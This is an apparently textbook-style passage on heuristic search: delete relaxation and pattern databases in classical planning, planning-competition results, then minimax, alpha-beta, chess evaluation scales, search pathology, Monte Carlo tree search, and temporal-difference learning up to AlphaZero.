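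The shortest solution takes 6 moves, sliding tiles 8, 5, 7, 4, 5 and 8 in that order. Four moves can't be enough, because each would have to bring tile 7, 4 or 5 closer to its place, and only 6 and 8 can move first. Five moves are also too few, because each move changes the Manhattan distance by exactly 1, so an odd number of moves can't take it from 4 to 0.

The Manhattan distance is never lower than the number of misplaced tiles, because it comes from a relaxed puzzle that keeps one more rule. Keeping more rules can only raise the estimate, but it usually makes the relaxed problem harder to solve. Both heuristics are quick to compute because the tiles no longer block each other, so a program can deal with each tile separately.

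### Ignoring what actions delete

In the sliding-tile puzzle, a person decided which rules to drop, but a general-purpose planner has to find a relaxation for problems its programmer has never seen, using only a formal description of the actions. In the simplest such language, STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971, a state is a set of facts and the goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions that must hold before it, an *add list* of facts it makes true, and a *delete list* of facts it makes false.

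Gripper, the problem from the previous section in which a two-armed robot carries balls from room A to room B, is easy to write in this form. For the robot to pick up a ball in room A with its left arm, the robot and the ball must both be in room A, and the arm must be free. The action adds the fact that the left arm holds the ball, and deletes the facts that the ball is in room A and that the arm is free.

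The *delete relaxation* empties every delete list, so once a fact is true, it stays true. An arm that has picked up a ball is still free to pick up another, and a robot that has moved to room B is also still in room A. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF (2001) uses this relaxation, and *The FF Planning System* defines it formally. Every plan for the original problem also works in the relaxed one, because the same actions produce at least the same facts. The minimum cost of a relaxed plan, written h+, is therefore admissible and consistent. With twenty balls, the robot needs 59 steps in the original problem. In the relaxed problem it can pick up all twenty balls, move once and put them all down, so h+ is 41.

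Finding some relaxed plan is easy because no action in the relaxed problem makes a true fact false. A program can apply every action whose preconditions hold, and repeat until it reaches the goal or no new facts appear. Bylander proved in 1994 that a program can decide in polynomial time whether a relaxed plan exists, as *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) notes. If none exists, the goal is also unreachable in the original problem, and the planner can discard the state.

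Finding an optimal relaxed plan is much harder. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) describes h+ as NP-complete and impractical to compute, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from actions that help with several goals at once. Suppose each action hires one worker with several skills, and the goal is a team that has every skill. These actions delete nothing, so the relaxation leaves the problem unchanged, and an optimal plan hires the smallest team that covers all the skills. This is the set-cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

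### Approximating h+

Planners approximate h+ by estimating the cost of each fact separately. In a state s, let

cost(p) = 0 if p already holds in s, and otherwise cost(p) = min over actions a that add p of [ c(a) + Σ cost(q) ],

where the sum runs over the preconditions q of a. The heuristic *h-add* is the sum of cost(p) over the facts in the goal. Replacing both sums with maxima gives *h-max*, which counts only the most expensive precondition or goal.

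To compute *h-FF*, a planner uses the costs to pick the lowest-cost action for each fact. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) gives a version that works backwards from the goal, collects the chosen actions in one set and adds up their costs, counting an action that serves several goals only once.

In a Gripper problem with two balls and the robot in room A, h-add counts one step to pick up a ball and one step to reach room B. Putting a ball down in room B requires both and adds another step, so h-add gives 3 for each ball and 6 in total. The real plan has five steps: pick up both balls, move, and put both down. h-add overestimates because it counts the move once for each ball. The table also includes a twenty-ball problem and one in which the rooms are ten moves apart.

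| Problem | h-max | h+ | h-FF | h-add | True cost h\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 balls, 1 move between rooms | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 balls, 1 move between rooms | 2 | 41 | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| 2 balls, 10 moves between rooms | 11 | 14 | 14 | 24 | 14 |

*FFRob* (2016), a paper on robot planning, describes h-add as optimistic because it ignores deletions and pessimistic because it counts shared actions more than once. With twenty balls, these errors happen to almost cancel, but when the rooms are ten moves apart, h-add counts the whole journey twice.

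h-max never exceeds h+, so it is admissible, but it is the same for twenty balls as for two. It gives A\* almost no information about how much work remains. *FFRob* reports that it offers weaker guidance in practice, and *Marvin* (2011) likewise describes the sum as more informative than the maximum.

h-FF corrects the double counting without solving the hard problem. The original version in FF finds a relaxed plan in polynomial time and counts its actions. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) proves that the result equals h+ if no fact has more than one action that adds it, since the planner then has no choices to get wrong. Otherwise the relaxed plan may cost more than the cheapest one, and h-FF can even exceed h\*. Planners that must return a cheapest plan therefore can't rely on it in A\*, but it became a standard choice for planners that accept any plan, and researchers now use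 it as a baseline for heuristics written by machines.

### Abstraction and pattern databases

While the delete relaxation keeps every fact and changes the actions, an *abstraction* drops part of the description of a state, so that many states merge into one. In Gripper, for example, a program could track the robot and one ball and ignore the other nineteen. Every step in the original problem either leads from one merged state to another or stays within the same one, so the exact distance between merged states is again an admissible heuristic.

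If there are few enough merged states, a program can search backwards from the goal once, record every distance in a table, and look up the estimates during the main search. Culberson and Schaeffer (1996) introduced these tables, which they called *pattern databases*, and applied them to the Fifteen Puzzle. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, used them to find what he believed were the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled cubes.

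Rubik's Cube has eight movable corner pieces, twelve movable edge pieces and about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ reachable states. One move is a turn of any face by 90 or 180 degrees. Korf first considered a version of the Manhattan distance, which adds up the moves each edge piece would need on its own. It divides the sum by four because every turn moves four edge pieces. This estimate averages 5.5 moves. Korf calculated that IDA\* would take more than 250 years using this estimate to solve a cube 18 moves from the goal.

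He then built three tables. One ignored the edges and stored the exact number of moves needed to solve the corners from each of their 88,179,840 arrangements. The other two each did the same for six of the edge pieces, which have 42,577,920 arrangements. Together the tables occupied 82 megabytes and took about an hour to compute. For each state, the program looked up all three numbers and used the largest, which averaged 8.878 moves.

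With this heuristic, IDA\* solved all ten of Korf's random cubes. One took 16 moves, three took 17 and six took 18. For the hardest cube, the program generated about a trillion states, which takes roughly 17 days at 700,000 states a second.

Korf also gave an informal argument for how the running time depends on memory. Let n be the number of states in the puzzle, m the number of entries in the tables and b the average number of new moves at each state. A typical solution has length d ≈ log_b n, because a search has to go about that deep to reach n states. By the same reasoning, the average entry in a table of m states is e ≈ log_b m. If a heuristic that averages e saves e levels of search, the number of states generated is about

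b^(d − e) = n/m.

Doubling the memory should therefore halve the number of nodes generated. For the cube, n/m is about 250 billion, and the search generated an average of 353 billion nodes over the ten problems.

This agreement depends on two errors that partly cancel. The true average entry is higher than log_b m, because many sequences of moves lead to the same arrangement. But a heuristic also saves fewer levels than its average suggests, because the search cuts off states with high estimates and mostly visits states with low ones. Using the measured average of about 9, the predicted number of states for a complete search to depth 17 is 1.37 billion, but Korf's program generated about 122 billion. Grumser (2022), in a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, built nearly a terabyte of tables and found that the combined formula nevertheless held for databases about a thousand times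 larger than Korf's.

Researchers have since extended the method to problems with numeric quantities such as fuel, where the number of states can be infinite. Heidelberg University's *Count Downward*, an entrant in the 2026 International Planning Competition, uses pattern databases for such problems.

### Combining heuristics

The maximum of several admissible heuristics is also admissible, since none of them exceeds h\*. If they are all consistent, so is the maximum. However, the maximum uses only the largest estimate for each state. Adding Korf's two edge tables to the corner table raised the average estimate only from 8.764 to 8.878, although he found that even this sped up the search significantly.

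Adding the estimates would use all of them, but one turn of the cube moves both corners and edges, so the sum could count the same turn three times. The Manhattan distance avoids this problem because each move in the sliding-tile puzzle moves only one tile.

*Cost partitioning* makes it safe to add heuristics in general. It divides the cost of each action among the heuristics, so that the shares add up to no more than the full cost. Let cᵢ(a) be heuristic i's share of the cost of action a, and let hᵢ be its estimate when actions cost only that much. Then, summing over the actions in a cheapest real plan from n,

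Σᵢ hᵢ(n) ≤ Σᵢ Σₐ cᵢ(a) ≤ Σₐ c(a) = h\*(n).

The first inequality holds because each hᵢ is admissible for its own costs. Korf's division by four is a special case that assigns a quarter of a turn's cost to each of the four edge pieces the turn moves.

Suppose a planner has twenty heuristics for the twenty-ball Gripper problem, each of which tracks the robot and one ball. Each gives an estimate of 3, for picking up the ball, moving, and putting it down. The maximum of these estimates is 3, and their sum is 60, which exceeds the true cost of 59. If each heuristic includes the full cost of picking up and putting down its own ball but only a twentieth of the cost of a move, each estimate becomes 2.05 and the sum is 41. This sum is admissible and much closer to the true cost than the maximum is.

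Dividing the costs well is a problem in itself, because the best division can differ from state to state. *Saturated cost partitioning* goes through the heuristics in order, giving each one only the share of the costs required to keep its estimates unchanged and passing the remainder to the next. In Gripper, the first ball's heuristic would use the whole cost of the move and give 3, and the others would give 2 each, for a total of 41 again. *Ragnarok* (Drexler, Gnad and colleagues, 2023) describes Scorpion, a planner that combines abstraction heuristics this way and uses the result in A\*.

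### Results from planning competitions

The International Planning Competition has compared planners since 1998. In the 2023 optimal track, each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task, and scored a point for every task it solved with an optimal plan. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports the number of tasks solved in each of seven new domains. The table compares the top two entries with two baselines that the organisers ran. One baseline uses no heuristic, and the other uses LM-cut, an admissible approximation to h+.

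| Domain | Ragnarok | Scorpion 2023 | No heuristic | LM-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Labyrinth | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantum circuit layout | 13 | 14 | 7 | 12 |
| Recharging robots | 14 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Ricochet robots | 17 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Rubik's Cube | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Slitherlink | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 77 | 74 | 50 | 34 |

The LM-cut baseline did worse overall than the search without a heuristic. Part of the gap comes from the Rubik's Cube domain, where the effects of many actions depend on the state. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of the 22 competitors had little or no support for such effects, which probably also explains LM-cut's zero in that domain. But LM-cut still trails by 34 to 42 on the other six domains, probably because it takes time to compute at every state. It saves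 enough expansions to make up for that time in quantum circuit layout but not in ricochet robots.

The winner, Ragnarok, runs several planners in turn, not all of which use heuristics. On ordinary tasks it allots 898 seconds to Scorpion, 94 to a planner that uses LM-cut, and 716 to SymK, which has no heuristic and uses compact data structures to process large sets of states at once. Taitler and colleagues warn against using the ranking to judge which techniques are best, since any choice of seven domains favours some of them.

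*Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 planners from past competitions that accept any plan, running them on modern computers with the same enlarged tasks from 42 domains. HSP, which competed in 1998 with h-add, solved 37 tasks. FF, which competed in 2000 with h-FF, solved 537. LAMA, a 2008 planner that combines h-FF with other estimates, solved 644. The best of the 2023 planners, Levitron, solved 953.

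The heuristic alone cannot explain the jump from 37 to 537 tasks. C3, a 2008 planner that also searches with h-add, solved 451, so much of HSP's poor result must come from the rest of the program. The organisers ran LAMA as a baseline in 2023, and no entrant beat it in the track that rewarded finding a plan quickly.

### What a planner needs before it starts

A planner computes these heuristics from the action descriptions, so its guarantees hold only if the descriptions are correct. Suppose room A has a hatch through which the robot can tip all twenty balls into room B in one step, but the model omits it. The planner will return a 59-step plan and correctly report that it is the shortest in the model. Even h+, at 41, greatly overestimates the number of steps actually needed. If an action's description instead omits a fact that the action deletes, the planner may return a plan that fails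 when the robot tries it.

The goal also has to be a formal condition. A person's wish for a tidy room must be written as a list of facts, such as ball 7 being in room B. If the list omits a ball, that ball adds nothing to any of the estimates, and moving it brings the planner no closer to the goal.

The wording of a goal can matter even when its meaning stays the same. For example, the delete relaxation can't directly handle a goal that requires a fact to be false, because facts in the relaxed problem never become false. The usual remedy is to add a new fact that means the opposite. The 2023 tasks in the Slitherlink domain, which is based on a logic puzzle, had goals of this kind. Very few planners solved any of them as written, but Taitler and colleagues report that planners did much better after an automatic tool rewrote the goals.

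Someone has to choose a relaxation that is quick to solve but still informative. Dropping every rule gives h = 0 and turns A\* into uniform-cost search, while keeping every rule gives h\*, which can be computed only by solving the original problem. Korf could spend an hour building his tables because they can be reused for every cube with the same solved state. A planner that is given each task only once has to build its tables and finish its search within the same 30 minutes. No general rule predicts which relaxation will be worth its computation time on a new task, and Drexler and colleagues set Ragnarok's time limits by comparing their planners' results on training problems.

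## Evaluating positions in game search

In the problems so far, one agent chose every step. In chess, an opponent chooses every second move, so a plan has to include an answer to each of the opponent's possible moves. Estimates also matter more in chess. A\* uses h to decide which state to expand next, and if h is admissible, a poor estimate only slows the search. A chess program runs out of time long before its search reaches the end of the game, so it has to choose a move by comparing estimates, and a poor estimate can make it lose.

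### Minimax with a depth limit

Chess involves no chance, both players see the whole board, and the rules bring every game to an end. It follows that in every position White can force a win, or Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. *Minimax* is the calculation that finds out which. Call the players Max and Min, and score a finished game +1 if Max wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Min wins. The value of any other position s is then

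V(s) = max over moves of V(s′) if Max is to move, and min over moves of V(s′) if Min is to move,

where s′ is the position after the move. V is the exact answer that an evaluation function tries to estimate, as h\* was for a route planner.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, explained why no machine could compute V for the opening position. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations, and 40 moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined one continuation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to calculate the first move.

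Programs therefore stop after a fixed number of *plies*, a ply being one move by one player. Hardly any positions at that depth are finished games, so most have no result to work backwards from. The program scores these with an evaluation function, then takes maxima and minima as if the scores were true values.

Kaindl's *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* gives a small example. Max has two moves, Min has two replies to each, and Max then has two moves again, which makes eight final positions. Their scores, from left to right, are 3, −2, 4, 9, −2, −1, 4 and −5. On the last ply Max would take the better of each pair, giving 3, 9, −1 and 4. After Max's first move, Min would choose the 3 over the 9, so Max will not reach the highest score in the tree. After the second, Min would choose the −1 over the 4. Max should therefore play the first move, which is worth 3.

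### Alpha–beta pruning

The program can get the same answer by scoring only five of the eight positions. The first two scores show that Min's first reply gives Max 3. The second reply starts with a 4, so it gives Max at least 4, and Min will prefer the first reply whatever the next score is. The program can therefore skip the 9. If Max makes the second move instead, Min can hold Max to −1. That is worse than the 3 Max gets from the first move, so the program can skip the last two positions.

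*Alpha–beta pruning* does this throughout the tree. It keeps two numbers: alpha, the score Max can already guarantee, and beta, the score Min can already hold Max to. When a position's value can no longer fall between them, the program skips the position's remaining moves. The value at the root and the chosen move are the same as in a full search, provided both searches break ties the same way.

The amount of work alpha–beta saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. With b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, a full search scores b^d positions. If the best move always comes first, alpha–beta scores only b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up and down. With 30 moves and six plies, that is 53,999 positions instead of 729 million. Shannon estimated that a six-ply search would take more than 16 minutes a move, assuming a microsecond for each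 position. At that rate, 53,999 positions would take about a twentieth of a second. If the worst moves always come first, alpha–beta saves nothing. Programs usually search to one ply, then two, then three, and use each search to order the moves for the next.

Modern engines also drop moves that merely look bad, which can change the result of the search. According to the documentation for Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, version 15.1 follows only about 1.5 moves per ply at depth 50. It therefore misses some short forced checkmates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth.

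### Shannon's weighted sum

Shannon's evaluation function is a weighted sum of features of the board, each measured as White's count minus Black's. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. He gave the king 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else combined. He subtracted half a point for each pawn that is doubled (behind another of its own colour), backward (left behind by its neighbours) or isolated (with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file), and added a tenth of a point for each legal move.

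In one quiet endgame, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on c6 and pawns on a7, b7, f7, g7 and h7.

| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Pawns | 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Weak pawns | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
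| Legal moves | 22 | 19 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | | +0.8 |

White's pawn on a2 is isolated. Each side's legal moves are counted as if it were that side's turn. The total puts White ahead by a little less than a pawn. Shannon called the last two weights rough estimates and thought that experiments should determine them.

### What the number should mean

The true value of this position is +1, 0 or −1, so 0.8 can't estimate it in the way that 35 minutes estimates a 40-minute drive. Shannon still thought a continuous scale was right, because players make mistakes. A player who is a queen ahead has an easy win, while a player who is one pawn ahead may have a very difficult one. The difference wouldn't matter between two perfect players.

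If that is the reason for having a scale, the score might as well be the probability of winning, as the British statistician I. J. Good proposed. Anyone can check such a score by collecting many positions scored 0.7 and counting how many the player went on to win. A material count of +0.8 cannot be checked this way because it does not predict how often the player will win. Kaindl complained that there was no satisfactory theory of what the usual scores meant, and no measure of how reliable they were.

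A probability of winning is a state value in the sense of the first section, so it depends on who is playing and how they act after the position. For example, Stockfish's documentation says that even a position with a negative score could end in a win against a weak opponent. Slides from the University at Buffalo note that the slope of the curve relating an engine's score to the expected result changes with the players' ratings.

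Draws also complicate evaluation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, counted a draw as half a win, so it estimated an *expected score*, P(win) + ½P(draw), instead of the probability of winning. An expected score of 0.5 can mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing, and a player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament would much prefer the second. LCZero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, addressed this in July 2019, when its networks began predicting the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately (LCZero, *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, 2020).

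Stockfish still prints a score in pawns, but its developers have redefined the pawn. Its evaluation now comes from a neural network whose output has little to do with the value of one, so they scale the printed number to make 1.0 mean a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong copy of the engine. The conversion is a logistic curve, which appears in a copy of the source code on Hugging Face:

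P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − x)/b)),

where x is the engine's internal score. The chance of losing comes from the same formula with −x. A revision listed in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) fitted the curve to about 109 million positions from two million games. It put a at 304 and b at about 61 for positions in which 58 of the original 78 points of material are still on the board. These constants give:

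| Printed score | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

The step from 0.5 to 1.0 is therefore worth about six times as much as the step from 0.0 to 0.5 or from 1.5 to 2.0. The chess website Lichess uses a much flatter curve, quoted in the forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*. It converts a one-pawn lead into a win percentage of only 59.

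The 2026 revision lowered a from 385 to 304, so a position that Stockfish used to print as about 0.8 is now printed as 1.0. The engine's moves stayed the same, because minimax only compares scores, and any conversion that preserves their order gives the same move. Good's proposal therefore matters to people who read and test the score, but it affects the choice of move only in methods that average scores, not in minimax.

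### The horizon effect and quiescence search

A weighted sum can badly misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. Suppose White's queen takes a protected pawn on the last ply of the search. The program counts White as a pawn up, though Black will take the queen next and leave White eight points down. Shannon proposed applying the formula only in *quiescent* positions, those with no immediate tactical threats. His test fails if, for example, a piece is under attack from a less valuable one or has more attackers than defenders. The program would follow each line until the position passed the test, going at least two moves deep and at most about ten.

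A fixed depth limit can also make a program lose material unnecessarily through the *horizon effect*, in which a delaying move pushes a loss past the depth limit and the program scores the position as if the loss had been avoided. Suppose that a program searches three plies and its bishop, worth 3, is trapped. After an ordinary move, the opponent takes the bishop on the second ply, for a score of −3. But the program can first offer a pawn with check. The opponent has to answer the check by taking the pawn, the program makes another move, and the search stops with a score of −1. The program therefore gives up the pawn, but the bishop is still trapped on the next turn, and the program ends up four points down instead of three.

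The usual remedy is *quiescence search*, which continues past the depth limit but only through captures and perhaps a few other forcing moves. Either player may also decline to capture and accept the position's current score, since chess doesn't require captures. In the example, the extra search finds that the opponent still takes the bishop. The pawn offer now scores −4 against −3 for an ordinary move, so the program keeps its pawn.

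A search limited to captures won't find a threat that develops without captures, such as a pawn that needs three more moves to become a queen. Kaindl points out that positions with several pieces under attack at once are also harder for such a search. If a pawn attacks two rooks, whether it wins one may depend on whether a rook can escape by giving check without capturing anything.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

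These remedies all deepen the search somewhere, and in practice deeper search makes programs stronger. The reason is less obvious, because the scores at the bottom of a deeper tree are still estimates, and taking maxima and minima of estimates can increase their errors. Suppose Max is to move, both available moves lead to lost positions, and the program scores a lost position as won with probability 0.1. Max's position is also lost, but the program will score it as won if it makes this error on either of the two positions. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

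The errors don't grow everywhere. If both moves led to won positions, the program would have to evaluate both incorrectly to get Max's position wrong, and the probability of that is only 0.01. The overall effect depends on how won and lost positions are arranged in the tree.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, found an infinite class of trees in which the growth wins. In the simplest of them, every position offers two moves. If the player to move is winning, one move keeps the win and the other loses it. If the player to move is losing, both moves lose. Let s be the chance that the program misreads a position that the player to move is winning, and t the chance that it misreads one that the player to move is losing. Searching one ply deeper changes these to

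t′ = 1 − (1 − s)² and s′ = t(1 − s).

The first formula is the calculation that gave 0.19. The second holds because a won position looks lost only if the program misreads the good move and reads the bad one correctly. When one of the two moves is right and the program guesses in a tie, it chooses correctly with probability 1 − (s + t)/2, where s and t are the error rates for the positions just after the move. Starting with both at 0.1:

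| Plies searched | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right move | 90% | 86% | 77% | 67% | 59% | 53% |

On the trees covered by Nau's theorem, a program would do best to search only one ply ahead. In these trees, every position where the choice of move matters has m right moves and n wrong ones. For almost any distribution of evaluation errors, and for all but finitely many pairs of m and n, the probability of choosing a right move approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper, the same as choosing at random. Deeper search also makes it more likely that all the moves get the same score. A search that reached the end of the game would still be perfect.

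Nau later showed the same effect, called *search pathology*, in a playable game that Judea Pearl had invented. The players fill a square board with wins and losses at random, then take turns cutting the board and discarding part of it, until the one remaining square decides the winner. Pearl found in 1983 that, in games of this sort, the evaluation function's error would have to fall by more than half with each extra ply to prevent pathology.

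### Why real games mostly escape

Chess programs behave differently. Kaindl reports an experiment by Ken Thompson in which versions of the chess program BELLE, identical except for their search depth, played one another. The program's rating rose from 1091 at three plies to 2320 at eight, about 250 points per ply. A 250-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 81 per cent. The eight-ply version beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½.

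Evaluation errors in chess are correlated, whereas Nau's model assumes they are independent. Two positions that differ by one move share nearly all their pieces, so an evaluation function that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the other. If it were always wrong about both or neither, the maximum over the two lost positions would be wrong with probability 0.1 instead of 0.19. A variant of Pearl's game isolates this factor. It has the same rules, but the players fill the board so that positions one move apart tend to be about equally good, and the pathology disappears.

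Early endings also help, because when a game can finish at any depth, some of the positions the program reaches are finished games, which it scores without error. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites analyses in which a pathological tree becomes normal once the chance that a position ends the game passes a threshold. Early endings probably aren't what prevents pathology in chess, though. In statistics that Kaindl cites from the program MERLIN, finished games usually made up less than 0.1 per cent of the positions in a search, and minimax helps even when the search reaches none.

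Pearl thought that the amplification of errors still harmed play in ordinary games and that other effects merely hid it. Kaindl disagreed, arguing that a program that tries every move spends most of its time on the consequences of terrible ones, so most of the final positions are hopeless for one side and easy to judge. A deeper search also finds forks and other tactics that don't show up in a count of material. His argument is informal, but it explains the size of BELLE's gains, which correlation between neighbouring positions can't explain alone. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) shows more formally that, in a model where positions have a range of true values instead of just won or lost, treating the error realistically is enough to remove the pathology.

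In an experiment listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal and Martin Smith replaced a chess program's evaluation function with random numbers and found that deeper search still improved play. The likely reason is that the maximum of many random numbers tends to be higher than the maximum of a few, so the program favours lines that leave it many moves and its opponent few, which is an advantage in chess.

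In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the Eight Puzzle. They report that all of them contain some situations in which looking further ahead gives worse decisions. Even so, a designer who has to pick one search depth for a whole game of chess should make it as large as time allows.

### Monte Carlo tree search

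In minimax, one wrongly scored position can determine the score at the root. Suppose a program scores wins as 1 and losses as 0, and Max has 100 moves, all of which lose. If the program scores each move wrongly with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the maximum score is 1 instead of 0 with probability 0.99997. The average of the 100 scores is about 0.1, which is close to the correct value of 0.

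*Monte Carlo tree search* works with averages. It starts with a tree that contains only the current position and repeats four steps:

1. Follow moves down the tree until reaching a position with an untried move.
2. Add the position after that move to the tree.
3. Play the game out from there with random or nearly random moves, and record the result. Programs such as AlphaZero use a network's estimate instead.
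4. Add the result to the running average of every position along the path.

When time is up, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

A plain average has an obvious fault. If the opponent has 30 replies, and one of them wins for him while the rest lose, random replies make the position look excellent for Max, with an average of about 0.97. Its true value is a loss. The program has to concentrate on the good replies without giving up too early on a move that did badly in its first few trials. In the UCT rule, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", the program picks the move i with the highest value of

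x̄ᵢ + c√(ln N / nᵢ),

where x̄ᵢ is the average result of the move for the player making it, nᵢ is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose that c = 1 and N = 100:

| Move | Trials | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

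The program tries C next, because ten trials are too few to rule it out. If C still averages 0.40 after ten more trials, its total will fall to about 0.89, and B will be narrowly ahead.

The scale now matters because the program adds results together. Averaging winning probabilities gives another winning probability, but averaging pawn scores can favor the worse option. By the Stockfish figures above, an even chance of 4.0 or 0.0 pawns averages 2.0, which is higher than a certain 1.5, but its expected game score is about 0.75, compared with about 0.96 for the certain 1.5.

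Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced UCT in 2006 and proved that it converges for a single agent acting under uncertainty if the number of steps is finite and the rewards are bounded. As the number of simulations grows, the chance of choosing a wrong action at the root tends to zero. Because of the logarithm, the program keeps trying every action but tries the inferior ones a shrinking fraction of the time, so the average at each state approaches the value of its best action. In a two-player game, where the rule picks the opponent's moves in the same way, the average approaches the minimax value.

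The theorem describes the limit, and a real search may stop far short of it. With the 30 replies above, the program soon finds the one that wins, but if the opponent's winning line needs five such moves in a row, the averages can stay misleadingly high for a very long time. In certain games designed to share some properties of chess, more simulations even make UCT's decisions worse over a wide range of settings. A later section describes Go positions that strong programs of this kind misjudge.

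## Learning or generating an evaluation function

Shannon set the weights of his chess formula by hand but thought that experiments should determine them. A program can run such experiments itself by playing games and adjusting its scores according to what happens next. The same idea works for puzzles and planning. More recently, researchers have used large language models to write heuristics as ordinary programs.

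### Learning from later scores

Arthur Samuel of IBM published the first well-known program that learned its evaluation function in 1959. It played checkers using a depth-limited minimax search and a weighted sum of features. For each position it could compute two scores, one directly from the weighted sum and one from a search several plies deep. Samuel assumed that the search score was usually better because it took the next few moves into account, so his program changed the weights to bring the direct score closer to it.

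Samuel's checkers program adjusted its evaluation formula to agree with its own search, without using the result of the game. A formula that gave every position the same score would agree perfectly and be useless. Samuel tried to prevent this by fixing the weight for being ahead in pieces, so that the other weights had to adjust around something that matters in checkers.

*Temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton named and analysed in 1988, uses the result as well. Let V(s) be the estimated chance of winning from state s. When play moves from s to the next state s′, the program makes the change

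V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)],

where α is a small step size. For a finished game, V is the actual result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the agent collects rewards or pays costs along the way, they go inside the brackets too.

An example of Sutton's shows why the next position's score can be a better target for learning than the game's result. Suppose a program reaches a new position, which it scores at 0.5, and then moves into a familiar one, which it scores at 0.1 because it wins only 10 per cent of its games from there. This time it happens to win. With α = 0.1, learning from the result would raise the new position's score to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. The temporal-difference update lowers it to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.46, which is the right direction, since the new position led to a bad one. The win still raises the score of the familiar position.

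However, the update copies any error in V(s′). Early in training the scores are almost arbitrary, and the effect of a result spreads back only one position per game. A common compromise, TD(λ), also applies each correction to earlier positions, multiplying it by a number λ between 0 and 1 for each step back. Setting λ = 0 gives the rule above, and λ = 1 amounts to learning from the game's result.

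When V is a formula or a neural network, the program changes each weight in proportion to its effect on V(s). In a weighted sum, the error of −0.4 above would lower the weight of a feature with value 2 by 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08, which would also change the score of every other position with that feature. If the program instead keeps a separate score for each state in a table, visits every state often enough and gradually shrinks α, the scores converge to the state values for the way of playing that produced the games. Convergence is not guaranteed in general for neural networks.

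### From TD-Gammon to today's chess engines

Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned backgammon by training a small neural network with TD(λ). Deep search takes a lot of computation in backgammon because each turn has many possible dice rolls and about twenty legal moves for each roll, so a program depends heavily on its evaluation function. The first version started with random weights and a plain description of the board. After 300,000 games against itself, it played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert moves. A later version added hand-designed features and a shallow search. After 1.5 million games against itself, it lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. The dice probably helped the program learn, since they lead to varied positions and bring even badly played games to an end.

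AlphaZero's network outputs the expected result of a position and a probability for each move. The program plays itself using Monte Carlo tree search, with the move probabilities guiding the search. It then adjusts the network so that the expected result moves closer to the game's final result, and the move probabilities move closer to the share of search trials that went to each move. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so training on its choices improves the network, which then improves play in the next round of games.

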